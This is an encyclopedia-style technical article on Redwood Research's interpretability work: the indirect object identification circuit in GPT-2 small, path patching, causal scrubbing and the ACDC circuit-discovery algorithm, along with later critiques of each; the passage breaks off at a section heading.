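# Redwood Research's influence on mechanistic interpretability

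## The indirect object identification circuit

Redwood Research is a nonprofit AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, California. Between 2021 and early 2023 it worked on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts perform. Its best-known result from those years is an explanation of how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, finishes the line "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt attributed most of this behaviour to 26 small parts of the model and described what each group of parts does. They wrote the paper at Redwood, and Steinhardt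 also had a post at the University of California, Berkeley.

The field was small at the time. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues had described circuits, groups of neurons that together detect something such as a curve, in image-recognition networks. In 2021 and 2022 researchers at Anthropic applied the approach to language models and found induction heads, parts of a model that continue repeated patterns. If A came before B earlier in the text, induction heads raise the score of B when A appears again. Explanations of this kind were detailed only for toy models and were still rough for large ones. The Redwood team wanted to explain in detail something that a real language model does with ordinary English.

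### Attention heads, ablation and patching

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. GPT-2 small is a transformer with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately. The model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every position. Heads and MLPs read from this vector and add their output to it.

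Only attention heads move information from one position to another. A head computes a query at the position it writes to, and a key and a value at each position it could read from. The match between query and key determines how strongly the head attends to a position, and the value determines what it copies from there. An earlier head can therefore affect a later head's queries, keys or values, and the IOI analysis depends on distinguishing these three effects.

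The Redwood team uses "circuit" to mean a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. Researchers find out what a component contributes by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's average output as a constant, so they used mean ablation instead. This substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of sentences, which removes only what varies within that set. Resampling ablation inserts the component's output from some other input. Researchers make the same kind of swap in activation patching. They run the model on one sentence, give one component the value it had on a carefully chosen second sentence, and see how the answer changes.

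The choice of reference set mattered a great deal. Every IOI sentence repeats one name, so an average over IOI sentences still contains information about the duplication. When the team used these averages in early experiments, knocking out the heads that detect duplicates had little effect. They switched to sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names (the ABC set), where no name repeats and none is the obvious answer.

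### The algorithm and the heads that carry it out

The team generated IOI sentences from 15 templates, filling in first names, places and objects. They mainly measured the logit difference, which is the indirect object's score minus the subject's ("Mary" minus "John"). Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The model gave the indirect object an average probability of only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

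Three steps are enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues matched these steps to seven classes of heads. In the usual notation, 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
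| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repeat by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
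| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over much of the name movers' work when those are knocked out |

Counted as pairs of a head and a token position, the circuit is 1.1% of what the model has available.

### Tracing the circuit back with path patching

Plain activation patching cannot show whether a head acts on the output itself or works through other heads. The team devised path patching to separate the two. In its original form the method has a sender, which is one attention head, and a receiver, which is either the final output or the queries, keys or values of some later heads. It goes as follows:

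1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on its ABC counterpart, and store all activations.
2. Run the IOI sentence again with the sender's output taken from the ABC sentence. Hold every other head at its stored IOI value, but let the MLPs recompute. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the IOI sentence a last time, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it compute as normal.

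Because the other heads stay frozen in step 2, the sender's influence can reach the receiver only directly or through MLPs. A large fall in the logit difference in step 3, averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs, means that the connection matters. (Redwood later put the method in a more general form.)

The team started at the output and worked backwards. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out as directly helping the model predict the indirect object. Their average attention probability on the indirect object was 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed name tokens through the heads' weights alone, as if each head attended only to the name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

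Next they made the name movers' queries the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching these heads moved the name movers' attention back towards "John". The heads signal both which name to avoid and which position to avoid. The team separated the two signals by patching in outputs from sentences with the names changed, the positions swapped, or both. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T, where P is 1 for the true position signal and −1 for a swapped one, and T is 1 for the true name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. The average error was 7% of the baseline. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of identity, which means GPT-2 small mostly passes along the position of the repeated name.

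The S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from elsewhere. The team found the duplicate token and induction heads by path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values, and the previous token heads by patching into the induction heads' keys. The induction heads were a surprise, since Anthropic's researchers had described them as predicting the next token in a repeated sequence, and here they supply a position. The team did not establish how they do so. The paper also barely studies the MLPs, although knocking out all of them after the first layer turns the logit difference negative (−1.1).

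### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A plausible explanation of the 26 heads could still be wrong or incomplete, so the paper introduced three numerical criteria for evaluating it, which later work on circuits adopted and debated. In these criteria, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated.

**Faithfulness** means that the circuit alone performs like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The difference was 0.46 against a whole-model score of 3.56, which means the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

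**Completeness** requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where C∖K and M∖K are the circuit and the model without those heads. This test is needed because models can have redundant mechanisms. If a model has two mechanisms, either of which gives the right answer, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. But when that mechanism is removed from both, the circuit fails while the model still works.

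**Minimality** requires that for each head v in the circuit C, there is some set K of other heads such that removing v on top of K changes the score noticeably, that is, |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. With the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing 8.10 took the score from 1.01 to 0.24. This is a weak requirement, since the weakest backup heads met it with a change from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the model's logit difference.

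The circuit's 26 heads have too many subsets K to check them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the incompleteness stayed small. Then they built sets greedily, adding at each step the head that most increased the incompleteness. Some of these sets had an incompleteness as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes (one had two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head), and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing. They report that the circuit fails this test, the hardest one they set.

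A smaller "naive" circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. It leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and the weaker duplicate and induction heads, yet its faithfulness gap was 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46. Knockout figures in the paper's appendix suggest that this is because the naive circuit omits both heads that lower the score and heads that raise it, so the omissions largely cancel. With one negative head already gone, removing the other raised the circuit's score from 3.13 to 4.07, and removing a weak induction head as well brought it back to 3.33. The omissions stop cancelling under knockouts. When the name movers are removed from the whole model, the backup heads keep the behaviour going, but the naive circuit has no heads left to write the name. Random and class-by-class knockouts showed this difference clearly, though both circuits did about equally badly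 under the greedy search.

The team also used the circuit to predict a failure. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the other name should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the subject 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning the subject again had no such effect (0.4%). The team conceded that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

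### Backup heads and negative heads

Two findings did not fit the three-step algorithm, and both have led to further research. First, when the team knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now wrote the name to the output. Second, even before the knockout, heads 10.7 and 11.10 had been reducing the model's preference for the correct name.

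Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages robustness. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one increased its contribution. Dropout may still contribute to the effect in GPT-2, but the effect does not require it.

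Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair outside special tasks by ablating single heads in several model families on ordinary text. They measured it as the difference between a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score and the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads, but it was partial and varied widely between tokens. Perhaps 30% of it came from the model's final normalisation step rather than from other heads or neurons. Removing a head shrinks the residual stream, and the normalisation step then scales up what remains.

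The negative heads now have a fairly good explanation. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, across general web text. If earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect. In IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", a word already in the sentence, so the head suppresses it. When the name movers are ablated, the head has nothing to suppress. The two negative heads together produced 39% of the self-repair in IOI. The backup heads instead attend more to a name when the name movers are not already copying it.

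*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes whether "repair" is the right word. It varied the name movers' signal gradually instead of deleting it, as earlier studies had. Seven of the ten late IOI heads tested responded linearly, and all seven already opposed the name movers in the intact model. On this reading, ablation removes the signal these heads were already opposing and does not switch anything on. The evidence is strongest for head 10.7, whose slope was seven times the next largest. Two backup heads showed no measurable response, so the account explains the negative heads better than the backups.

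Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, treat the backups as dormant parts that matter only after damage. In their experiments, removing the three name movers cut a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, but removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate effects added together. They ranked heads by how much more each one mattered once the name movers were gone. This identified the eight documented backups far better than any score they took from the intact model (0.941 against 0.665, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Both accounts imply that a small loss after deleting a component does not show that the component was unimportant.

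### A standard test case, and two ways of scoring it

IOI is a good task for developing interpretability methods because each sentence has one right answer, contrasting sentences are easy to generate, and researchers can compare their results against a published list of attention heads and their roles. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, describes IOI as "the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature" and uses Redwood's head classes to check its own algorithms. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends the task to larger models, including LLaMA-3.1 and Gemma-2. The circuit is now so familiar that GPT-5 recited its main parts when asked, in an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), though it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

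Some of this use goes beyond what the original paper claimed for the circuit. *S^3martCirc* (2026), a method for finding circuits automatically, treats the 26 heads as ground truth, even though the original paper reports that the circuit is substantially incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that the circuit accounts for GPT-2 small's correct answers much better than for its mistakes. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's mistakes.

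Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) also studied failures, in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts and looked for internal features that were more active when it went wrong. The model was right 79.7% of the time, which they describe as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, but they measured success differently. They counted a success whenever the model scored the indirect object higher than the subject. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write freely and counted a success only if the first word was exactly the right name. A model that continues with "the" or "her" fails their test even if it scores "Mary" well above "John". Zhang and colleagues used the two-name comparison and found GPT-2 small right on 99,116 of 100,000 newly generated prompts, which supports the original result.

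Of the 61 wrong answers in free writing, 42 came from the 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys"; the failure rate on all other prompts was 7.5%. This is probably because "the" is a natural next word after "gave the keys to", as in "the keys to the car". Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected interference from a feature that responds to cryptographic keys, but accuracy on those prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4% with that feature switched off. The object, which the three-step algorithm does not use, can also matter on the more lenient two-name comparison. Zhang and colleagues added omitted heads to the Redwood circuit until it reproduced 137 more of the model's mistakes, then replaced what those heads read from the object word with what they would have read from "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases.

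## Causal scrubbing and path patching as tests of an explanation

The IOI criteria measure whether a list of heads is correct, but not whether each head computes what the researchers say it does. Other interpretability papers used different methods to check such claims. Anthropic's researchers offered six lines of evidence about induction heads. Kevin Meng and colleagues, who studied where GPT-2 stores facts, altered the neurons involved and checked that the model then gave the edited fact. Anyone assessing an explanation had to understand it in depth and use their own judgement.

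In December 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a common test for explanations. A researcher writes the explanation in a fixed format. An algorithm then derives every change to the model's activations that should make no difference if the explanation is true, makes them all at once, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

### Writing down a hypothesis and scrubbing the model

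A causal scrubbing hypothesis consists of:

- **G**, a graph of the model's computation. Its nodes are parts of the model, such as attention heads, and its edges show which parts feed into which. Researchers may split or merge nodes as long as the graph still gives the model's output on every input in the dataset.
- **I**, an interpretation graph, whose nodes compute things a person can understand.
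- **c**, a mapping that pairs each node of I with its own node of G. Wherever two nodes of I are connected, their counterparts in G must be connected too.

Any part of G without a counterpart in I counts as irrelevant to the behaviour. The mapping specifies only which inputs a part should treat alike, not how the part encodes its information. G usually includes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts, so the hypothesis has to explain the model's average loss on a dataset.

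Redwood's example is a model that reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether at least one of these is true, while part C and the third number are irrelevant. The inputs (5,6,7) and (8,0,4) both start with a number above 3, so A's activations on the two inputs should be interchangeable. The same goes for D, but not for B, because the second number is above 3 only in the first input.

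The algorithm applies this reasoning throughout the network:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and keep its correct answer for calculating the loss.
2. Start at the output and look at the nodes that feed into it. For each one with a counterpart in I, draw a random input on which that counterpart has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the feeding nodes without a counterpart, draw one input entirely at random and use their activations on it.
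4. Treat each input drawn in step 2 as the new reference for its node, and repeat steps 2 and 3 further back until you reach the model's inputs.
5. Calculate the output from this patchwork, and average the loss over many reference inputs.

Suppose the reference is (5,6,7) and the algorithm draws (8,0,4) for D. A must get its first number from an input where that number is above 3, and B must get its second number from an input where that number is 3 or less. C's activation can come from any input. One part of a network often feeds several others, which may now need different versions of its output, so the algorithm in effect gives every path from input to output its own copy of the input. Redwood calls this "treeifying" the graph.

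Redwood reports the result as loss recovered:

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

For the parenthesis checker described below, L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. The score can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues warn in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a draft of the same work, that it "is not very meaningful as a fraction". The score is also hard to interpret without knowing how specific the hypothesis was. A hypothesis that all the information in every part of the model matters scores 100%, because it leaves the algorithm nothing to swap.

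### The case for resampling

These swaps are resampling ablations, whereas the IOI team had used mean ablation. Redwood Research defends the change by arguing that when people say a part of a model does not matter, they usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, even if later layers depend on its usual range of values. They rarely mean that the model ignores the output altogether, since replacing it with enormous numbers would almost always wreck the model. Inserting the part's output from a random other input directly tests whether the output carries relevant information, because the values stay typical but no longer depend on the current input.

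Zero and mean ablation instead replace a part's output with a constant that the part may never produce. If its outputs lie on a ring, for instance, their mean falls in the middle, where there are no outputs. The constant can also improve or worsen performance by chance. If it raises a model's estimates, ablation looks harmful where the estimates were already too high and beneficial where they were too low.

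Replacing a module's output with a constant also removes variation that the model may respond to. Redwood gives the hypothetical example of a model that normally relies on modules M1 and M2 but falls back on M3 when M2 outputs zero. Zeroing M2 triggers the fallback, so M2 appears unnecessary. Replacing M2's output with its output on a different input doesn't trigger the fallback, so performance drops. GPT-2 small's backup name movers caused a similar problem for the IOI team under mean ablation.

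I find this argument convincing as a reason to avoid arbitrary constants, but the result still depends on where the other input comes from.

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, a later Redwood paper, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model completes with another number 88.1% of the time. Replacing head 5.6's output with its output for a different number lowered this rate only to 88.0%, while adding random noise to the number in the head's input lowered it to 82.5%. The researchers suspect that the head helps detect that a number is present, a role that resampling cannot reveal when both prompts contain a number.

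### What the scores showed

Redwood first applied causal scrubbing to a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and if, reading from one end, the nesting depth never goes negative. Earlier work at Redwood had suggested that attention heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare the counts and that head 2.1 checks the depth.

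| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Two heads compare the counts, one checks the depth | 0.52 | 88% |
| The same, but the counting heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% |
| As above, with details of how the counting heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| As above, with details for the depth head instead | 0.68 | 84% |
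| As above, with both sets of details | 1.22 | 72% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% |

The high-level account held up well, but the most detailed version's score of 72% is misleading. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, and a model that ignored its input and always gave that probability would have a loss of 0.573. Redwood's researchers later acknowledged that their final hypothesis left the model doing worse than this. Their comment gives its score as both 80% and 72%. The loss of 1.22 corresponds to 72%, but even 80% would mean a loss of about 0.86, which is still worse than 0.573. The constant guess scores 87% on this scale, so the 84% hypothesis is also worse than a constant guess.

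The researchers defended the result by arguing that the original model is extremely confident, so a scrubbed version is penalized heavily for each mistake. They expected the scrubbed model to beat the constant guess comfortably if its outputs were rescaled. It still classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% from always answering "unbalanced". The 72% score is hard to interpret here, even though it sounds like most of an explanation.

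The test is also especially harsh on this model because head 2.1 detects a failure at any position. Under the detailed hypothesis, the algorithm can draw a separate input for each of up to 40 positions, and a single misleading input is enough to make the head signal "unbalanced".

Redwood's other experiment tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer language model without MLPs, using text where induction tends to help. In that account, a first-layer head adds information about the previous token to each position, and the induction head uses this to find the token to copy. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Causal scrubbing with the standard account as the hypothesis recovered only 35% of that difference. Some of the Anthropic researchers who wrote the induction paper had guessed the figure fairly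 closely beforehand, so the low score did not surprise them.

The researchers then allowed for more of what the first layer does. Many of its heads attend partly to the current token, which changes the information the induction heads receive, and the induction heads match on up to three consecutive tokens. With these additions the score rose to 76%. Leaving four first-layer heads unscrubbed brought it to 91%, but only by claiming less about them. A more specific version, which treats three of those heads as if they always attended to the current token, recovered 86%. (Redwood also gave the refined figure as 89%, which matches neither experiment.)

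Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, also applied causal scrubbing to the IOI circuit. The circuit kept about 50% of the model's logit difference when all MLPs were left intact, and 22% in a stricter version that limited the paths through MLPs. The IOI paper's own faithfulness test had given 87%. Variengien attributed the gap to resampling, which does more damage here than mean ablation, and to scrubbing's testing of individual paths, whereas the original test kept whole heads. The results varied widely from sentence to sentence. Variengien concluded that the explanation was weaker than the 87% had suggested, but not weak enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims.

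### False explanations that pass

Causal scrubbing can give evidence against a hypothesis, but a good score does not establish that the hypothesis is correct. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small artificial programs whose workings they knew, and it often did well. For a program that adds four digits in a certain order, they tried all 24 orderings as hypotheses, and the loss rose as the hypotheses became more wrong.

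They then built cases where causal scrubbing fails. One program reads two bits and returns the first, although the correct answer is 1 only when the bits differ, so it is right half the time. To test the false hypothesis that only the second bit matters, causal scrubbing replaces the first bit at random, which corrects some answers and spoils as many others. The average loss stays at 0.5, so the hypothesis appears to explain everything. The same thing happened with a program that did better than chance. It added up a list of numbers whose last entry was 1 or −1, and its total was always 2 too high. Testing a hypothesis that ignored the last number left the average error at 2.

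Such cancellation can happen only if the model makes errors, as most language models do. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at each example separately, which would expose it. Redwood chose averages deliberately, because comparing every output also penalises researchers for failing to explain random noise. Averages are reasonable if one only wants to know why a model does well on average, but the two-bit case shows how much they can hide.

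Other false hypotheses pass because the data don't distinguish them from the truth. If two features nearly always occur together, mistaking a detector of one for a detector of the other barely lowers the score. In the parenthesis checker, researchers could not tell from the 88% score that the counting heads also check the first character. The method also doesn't test how a node computes its output, so if a researcher describes one node as "sorts the list", any sorting procedure will pass. Researchers can also redraw the model's graph, and Chan and colleagues called this freedom one of the approach's biggest theoretical problems.

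Redwood Research pointed out that an incomplete explanation can look complete if it leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. It proposed letting an adversary add whatever detail changes the score most. In reply to Scheurer and colleagues, one of the method's developers later suggested thinking of causal scrubbing as a way to work out a strong prediction of a hypothesis, since a false hypothesis can make true predictions.

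### Path patching over sets of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed a simpler version of the test by extending the IOI team's path patching to any set of paths from a network's input to its output. A hypothesis specifies only which paths matter, not what the parts along them compute. Each run needs just two inputs, one for the important paths and one for the rest, whereas runs testing the full parenthesis hypothesis combined up to 51.

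Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to what it receives:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Numbering the copies gives

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four inputs are the same, this is the original network. To test the claim that f₁ does not use f₀'s output, a researcher changes only x₃.

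The *average unexplained effect* is the average difference between the original output and the output after patching all the supposedly unimportant paths. The difference can be, for example, the absolute change in loss. The *average total effect* is the same quantity when every path receives the other input. From these the paper calculates

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)

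Taking absolute differences before averaging prevents positive differences on some examples from cancelling negative ones on others. In the two-bit case above, the false hypothesis would score 0% on this measure instead of 100%. The paper also describes a version that compares average losses, which allows this cancellation again.

The researchers returned to induction in a two-layer model, this time on ordinary web text, and measured each explanation against a baseline in which the induction heads' paths do not matter. The standard account explained 28.2% of what the heads do. Adding paths for first-layer heads that attend to the current token raised this to 48.6%, and matching on up to three tokens raised it to 55.2%. Many of the words on which the patched model did worse were names that had already appeared, such as "Newport". One of the two induction heads seems to favour words that tend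 to recur, whether or not the preceding words match. Adding the paths for this behaviour raised the total to 73.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the causal scrubbing scores, since the text and the measure differ, but in both experiments the standard account explained well under half of what the heads do.

A high proportion explained means that the chosen paths are sufficient, but not necessarily that they are complete. If a network decides by a majority vote among identical parts, any majority of them explains 100% of the behaviour. The IOI paper's completeness criterion was meant to catch this kind of redundancy. The score also applies only to the text tested, so two paths that cancel out on that text count as unimportant, even if they would matter on other text.

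### What was new, and what others took up

Much of the technique behind these tests already existed. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, to language models. They changed "nurse" to "man" in "The nurse said that" and measured how much of the resulting shift from "she" to "he" passed through individual neurons and attention heads. Path patching extends this analysis to whole paths, an idea that statisticians had also developed earlier. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that their patched output is a version of Judea Pearl's path-specific effect.

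Causal scrubbing's closest predecessor is the interchange intervention, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues used in 2020 on Google's language model BERT. They gave part of the model the activation it had on another input and checked whether the answer changed as it would under a simple algorithm. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, the 2020 work concerned how models reason about word meanings and negation, and a 2021 paper developed the theory and applied it to harder sentences. Redwood's researchers knew this work and considered theirs importantly different, but one later acknowledged that they had forgotten to cite it.

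Redwood's swaps are interchange interventions restricted to cases where the answer should stay the same. Redwood added a procedure that takes a whole explanation, makes every permitted swap at once with separate inputs for separate paths, and returns a single number. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later called that number the core contribution in a review posted under Redwood Research's article, and doubted that anything simpler could have produced it. Using separate inputs makes the test stricter than interchange interventions on an ordinary network, but restricting the swaps makes it more lenient, because it never checks whether the model's answer changes when the explanation implies that it should.

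*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) fits both methods into one mathematical theory of when a simple causal model accurately summarises a complicated one. It describes path patching as a series of nested interchange interventions. It classes causal scrubbing with ablation, because scrubbing uses the interpretation graph only to choose which inputs to swap and never intervenes on the graph itself. On this account, a good scrubbing score shows that the behaviour survives the swaps, but not that changing a variable in the explanation has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network, which the theory requires of a full explanation.

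Later researchers adopted path patching more readily than causal scrubbing. Geiger and colleagues cite work on it by Hanna and others in 2023 and by Zhang and Nanda and Prakash and others in 2024. Path patching is less demanding, Redwood released code for it, and it helps in finding a circuit as well as in testing one, whereas causal scrubbing requires a worked-out explanation first. Shlegeris wrote that causal scrubbing had not had much follow-up, probably because it is fiddly to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and the field was not very focused on checking whether its explanations were faithful. Another researcher replied with some uses, mostly on toy models, including one in which an explanation of modular arithmetic held up well. Resampling also stayed in use longer than the full algorithm, and ACDC uses it to decide which connections to delete.

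## Automated circuit discovery and the standards for judging circuits

The IOI team found its circuit by hand, patching connections and deciding after each result where to look next. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) turned this search into an algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). Arthur Conmy had co-written the IOI paper, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another of the five authors, had helped develop causal scrubbing. Four of the five did part of the work at Redwood. They write that the work "would not have been possible" without Redwood's support through REMIX, its research programme in winter 2022–23, where a colleague also worked on an early prototype.

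Conmy and colleagues noticed that earlier circuit studies had followed the same routine. Researchers choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it, and a metric to measure it. They decide how finely to divide the model, for instance into attention heads or single neurons. Then they patch activations repeatedly to remove as many connections as they can. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates only the patching. Researchers still have to set up the task and work out what the remaining parts do.

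### How ACDC works

ACDC takes prompts that bring out the behaviour, matching "corrupted" prompts that do not, and a threshold τ. For IOI, the corrupted prompts are the ABC sentences with three unrelated names. The algorithm removes a connection by resampling ablation, giving the receiving component the value the sender had on the corrupted prompt.

The algorithm measures the damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the whole model's probabilities for the next token, P, and those of the reduced circuit, Q:

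D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log (P(y) / Q(y))

The sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows when the circuit gives little probability to tokens that the model finds likely. The search then goes as follows:

1. Start with the whole model as the circuit, and begin at the output.
2. Remove one of the connections that enter the current node, and calculate the average divergence over the prompts.
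3. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. When every connection into the node has had its turn, move one node back towards the input and repeat.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and removing three connections in turn adds 0.01, 0.20 and 0.03 to the divergence. Removing the first takes the divergence from 0 to 0.01, so ACDC leaves it out. Removing the second would take the divergence to 0.21, so ACDC puts it back. Removing the third takes the divergence from 0.01 to 0.04, so ACDC leaves it out too. The resulting circuit contains only the second connection and has a divergence of 0.04. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total, so a thousand removals that each added 0.001 would all pass and leave a divergence of 1.

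Conmy and colleagues describe each candidate circuit as a very simple causal scrubbing hypothesis, in which each path either matters or does not. All the paths that do not matter take their values from the same second prompt, so each test needs only one run of the model. ACDC's total compute depends mainly on the number of connections to test, which is about 32,000 in GPT-2 small.

### What ACDC found and missed

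ACDC's best-known result is on the "Greater-Than" task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien, who had also worked on IOI, had already traced the circuit for this behaviour by hand. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. On IOI, using 50 sentences from a single template, ACDC took eight minutes on one graphics processor and returned nine heads, all of them among the 26 in Redwood's circuit.

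These runs went well, but others went much worse. The researchers repeated the search over many thresholds and measured how well ACDC separated the connections in the published circuit from the rest. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but they drew the curves pessimistically, which lowers the scores.

| What ACDC tries to preserve | What replaces a removed connection | IOI | Greater-Than |
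|---|---|---|---|
| The model's probabilities (KL divergence) | Value on the corrupted prompt | 0.869 | 0.853 |
| The model's probabilities (KL divergence) | Zero | 0.539 | 0.701 |
| The task's own score | Value on the corrupted prompt | 0.589 | 0.461 |
| The task's own score | Zero | 0.447 | 0.491 |

The 68-connection circuit came from a run that used the task's own score, the setting that did worst on Greater-Than overall. The circuit shows what ACDC can do at a well-chosen threshold, but a researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour has no published circuit to help choose that threshold.

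ACDC also tends to miss the negative name movers. When it is set to keep the logit difference high, it does not find them at any threshold, because removing a head that lowers the right answer's score counts as an improvement. KL divergence works better because it measures change in either direction, but the negative heads still appeared only at very low thresholds. At a threshold of about 0.004, the circuit had 443 connections and included several heads that the IOI paper does not list.

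Redundancy causes a related problem. If either of two heads is enough to produce an output, ACDC removes whichever it tests first, because the other still produces the output, and then has to keep the other. The order of testing therefore determines which one of the two appears in the circuit.

Nobody can tell whether the extra heads in the IOI run were mistakes, because the "ground truth" was a human reconstruction that its makers had called incomplete. Conmy and colleagues also partly guessed its connections. The IOI paper groups heads into classes, so they joined every head in one class to every head in the classes it feeds and added links to the MLPs, for a total of 1,041 connections.

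Another of their test cases shows that such a standard can be misleading. Stefan Heimersheim, one of ACDC's authors, and Jett Janiak had worked out how a four-layer model fills in variable names in the documentation of Python code. They had no software to test their circuit of 37 connections at the time, and it turned out to give a wrong name a higher logit than the correct one, with a logit difference of −1.6 against the model's 0.48. ACDC found a circuit of 258 connections with a logit difference of 0.58 and less than a third of the earlier circuit's KL divergence. If the earlier circuit is treated as the "ground truth", at least 221 of those 258 connections count as errors.

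### Faster searches and smaller parts

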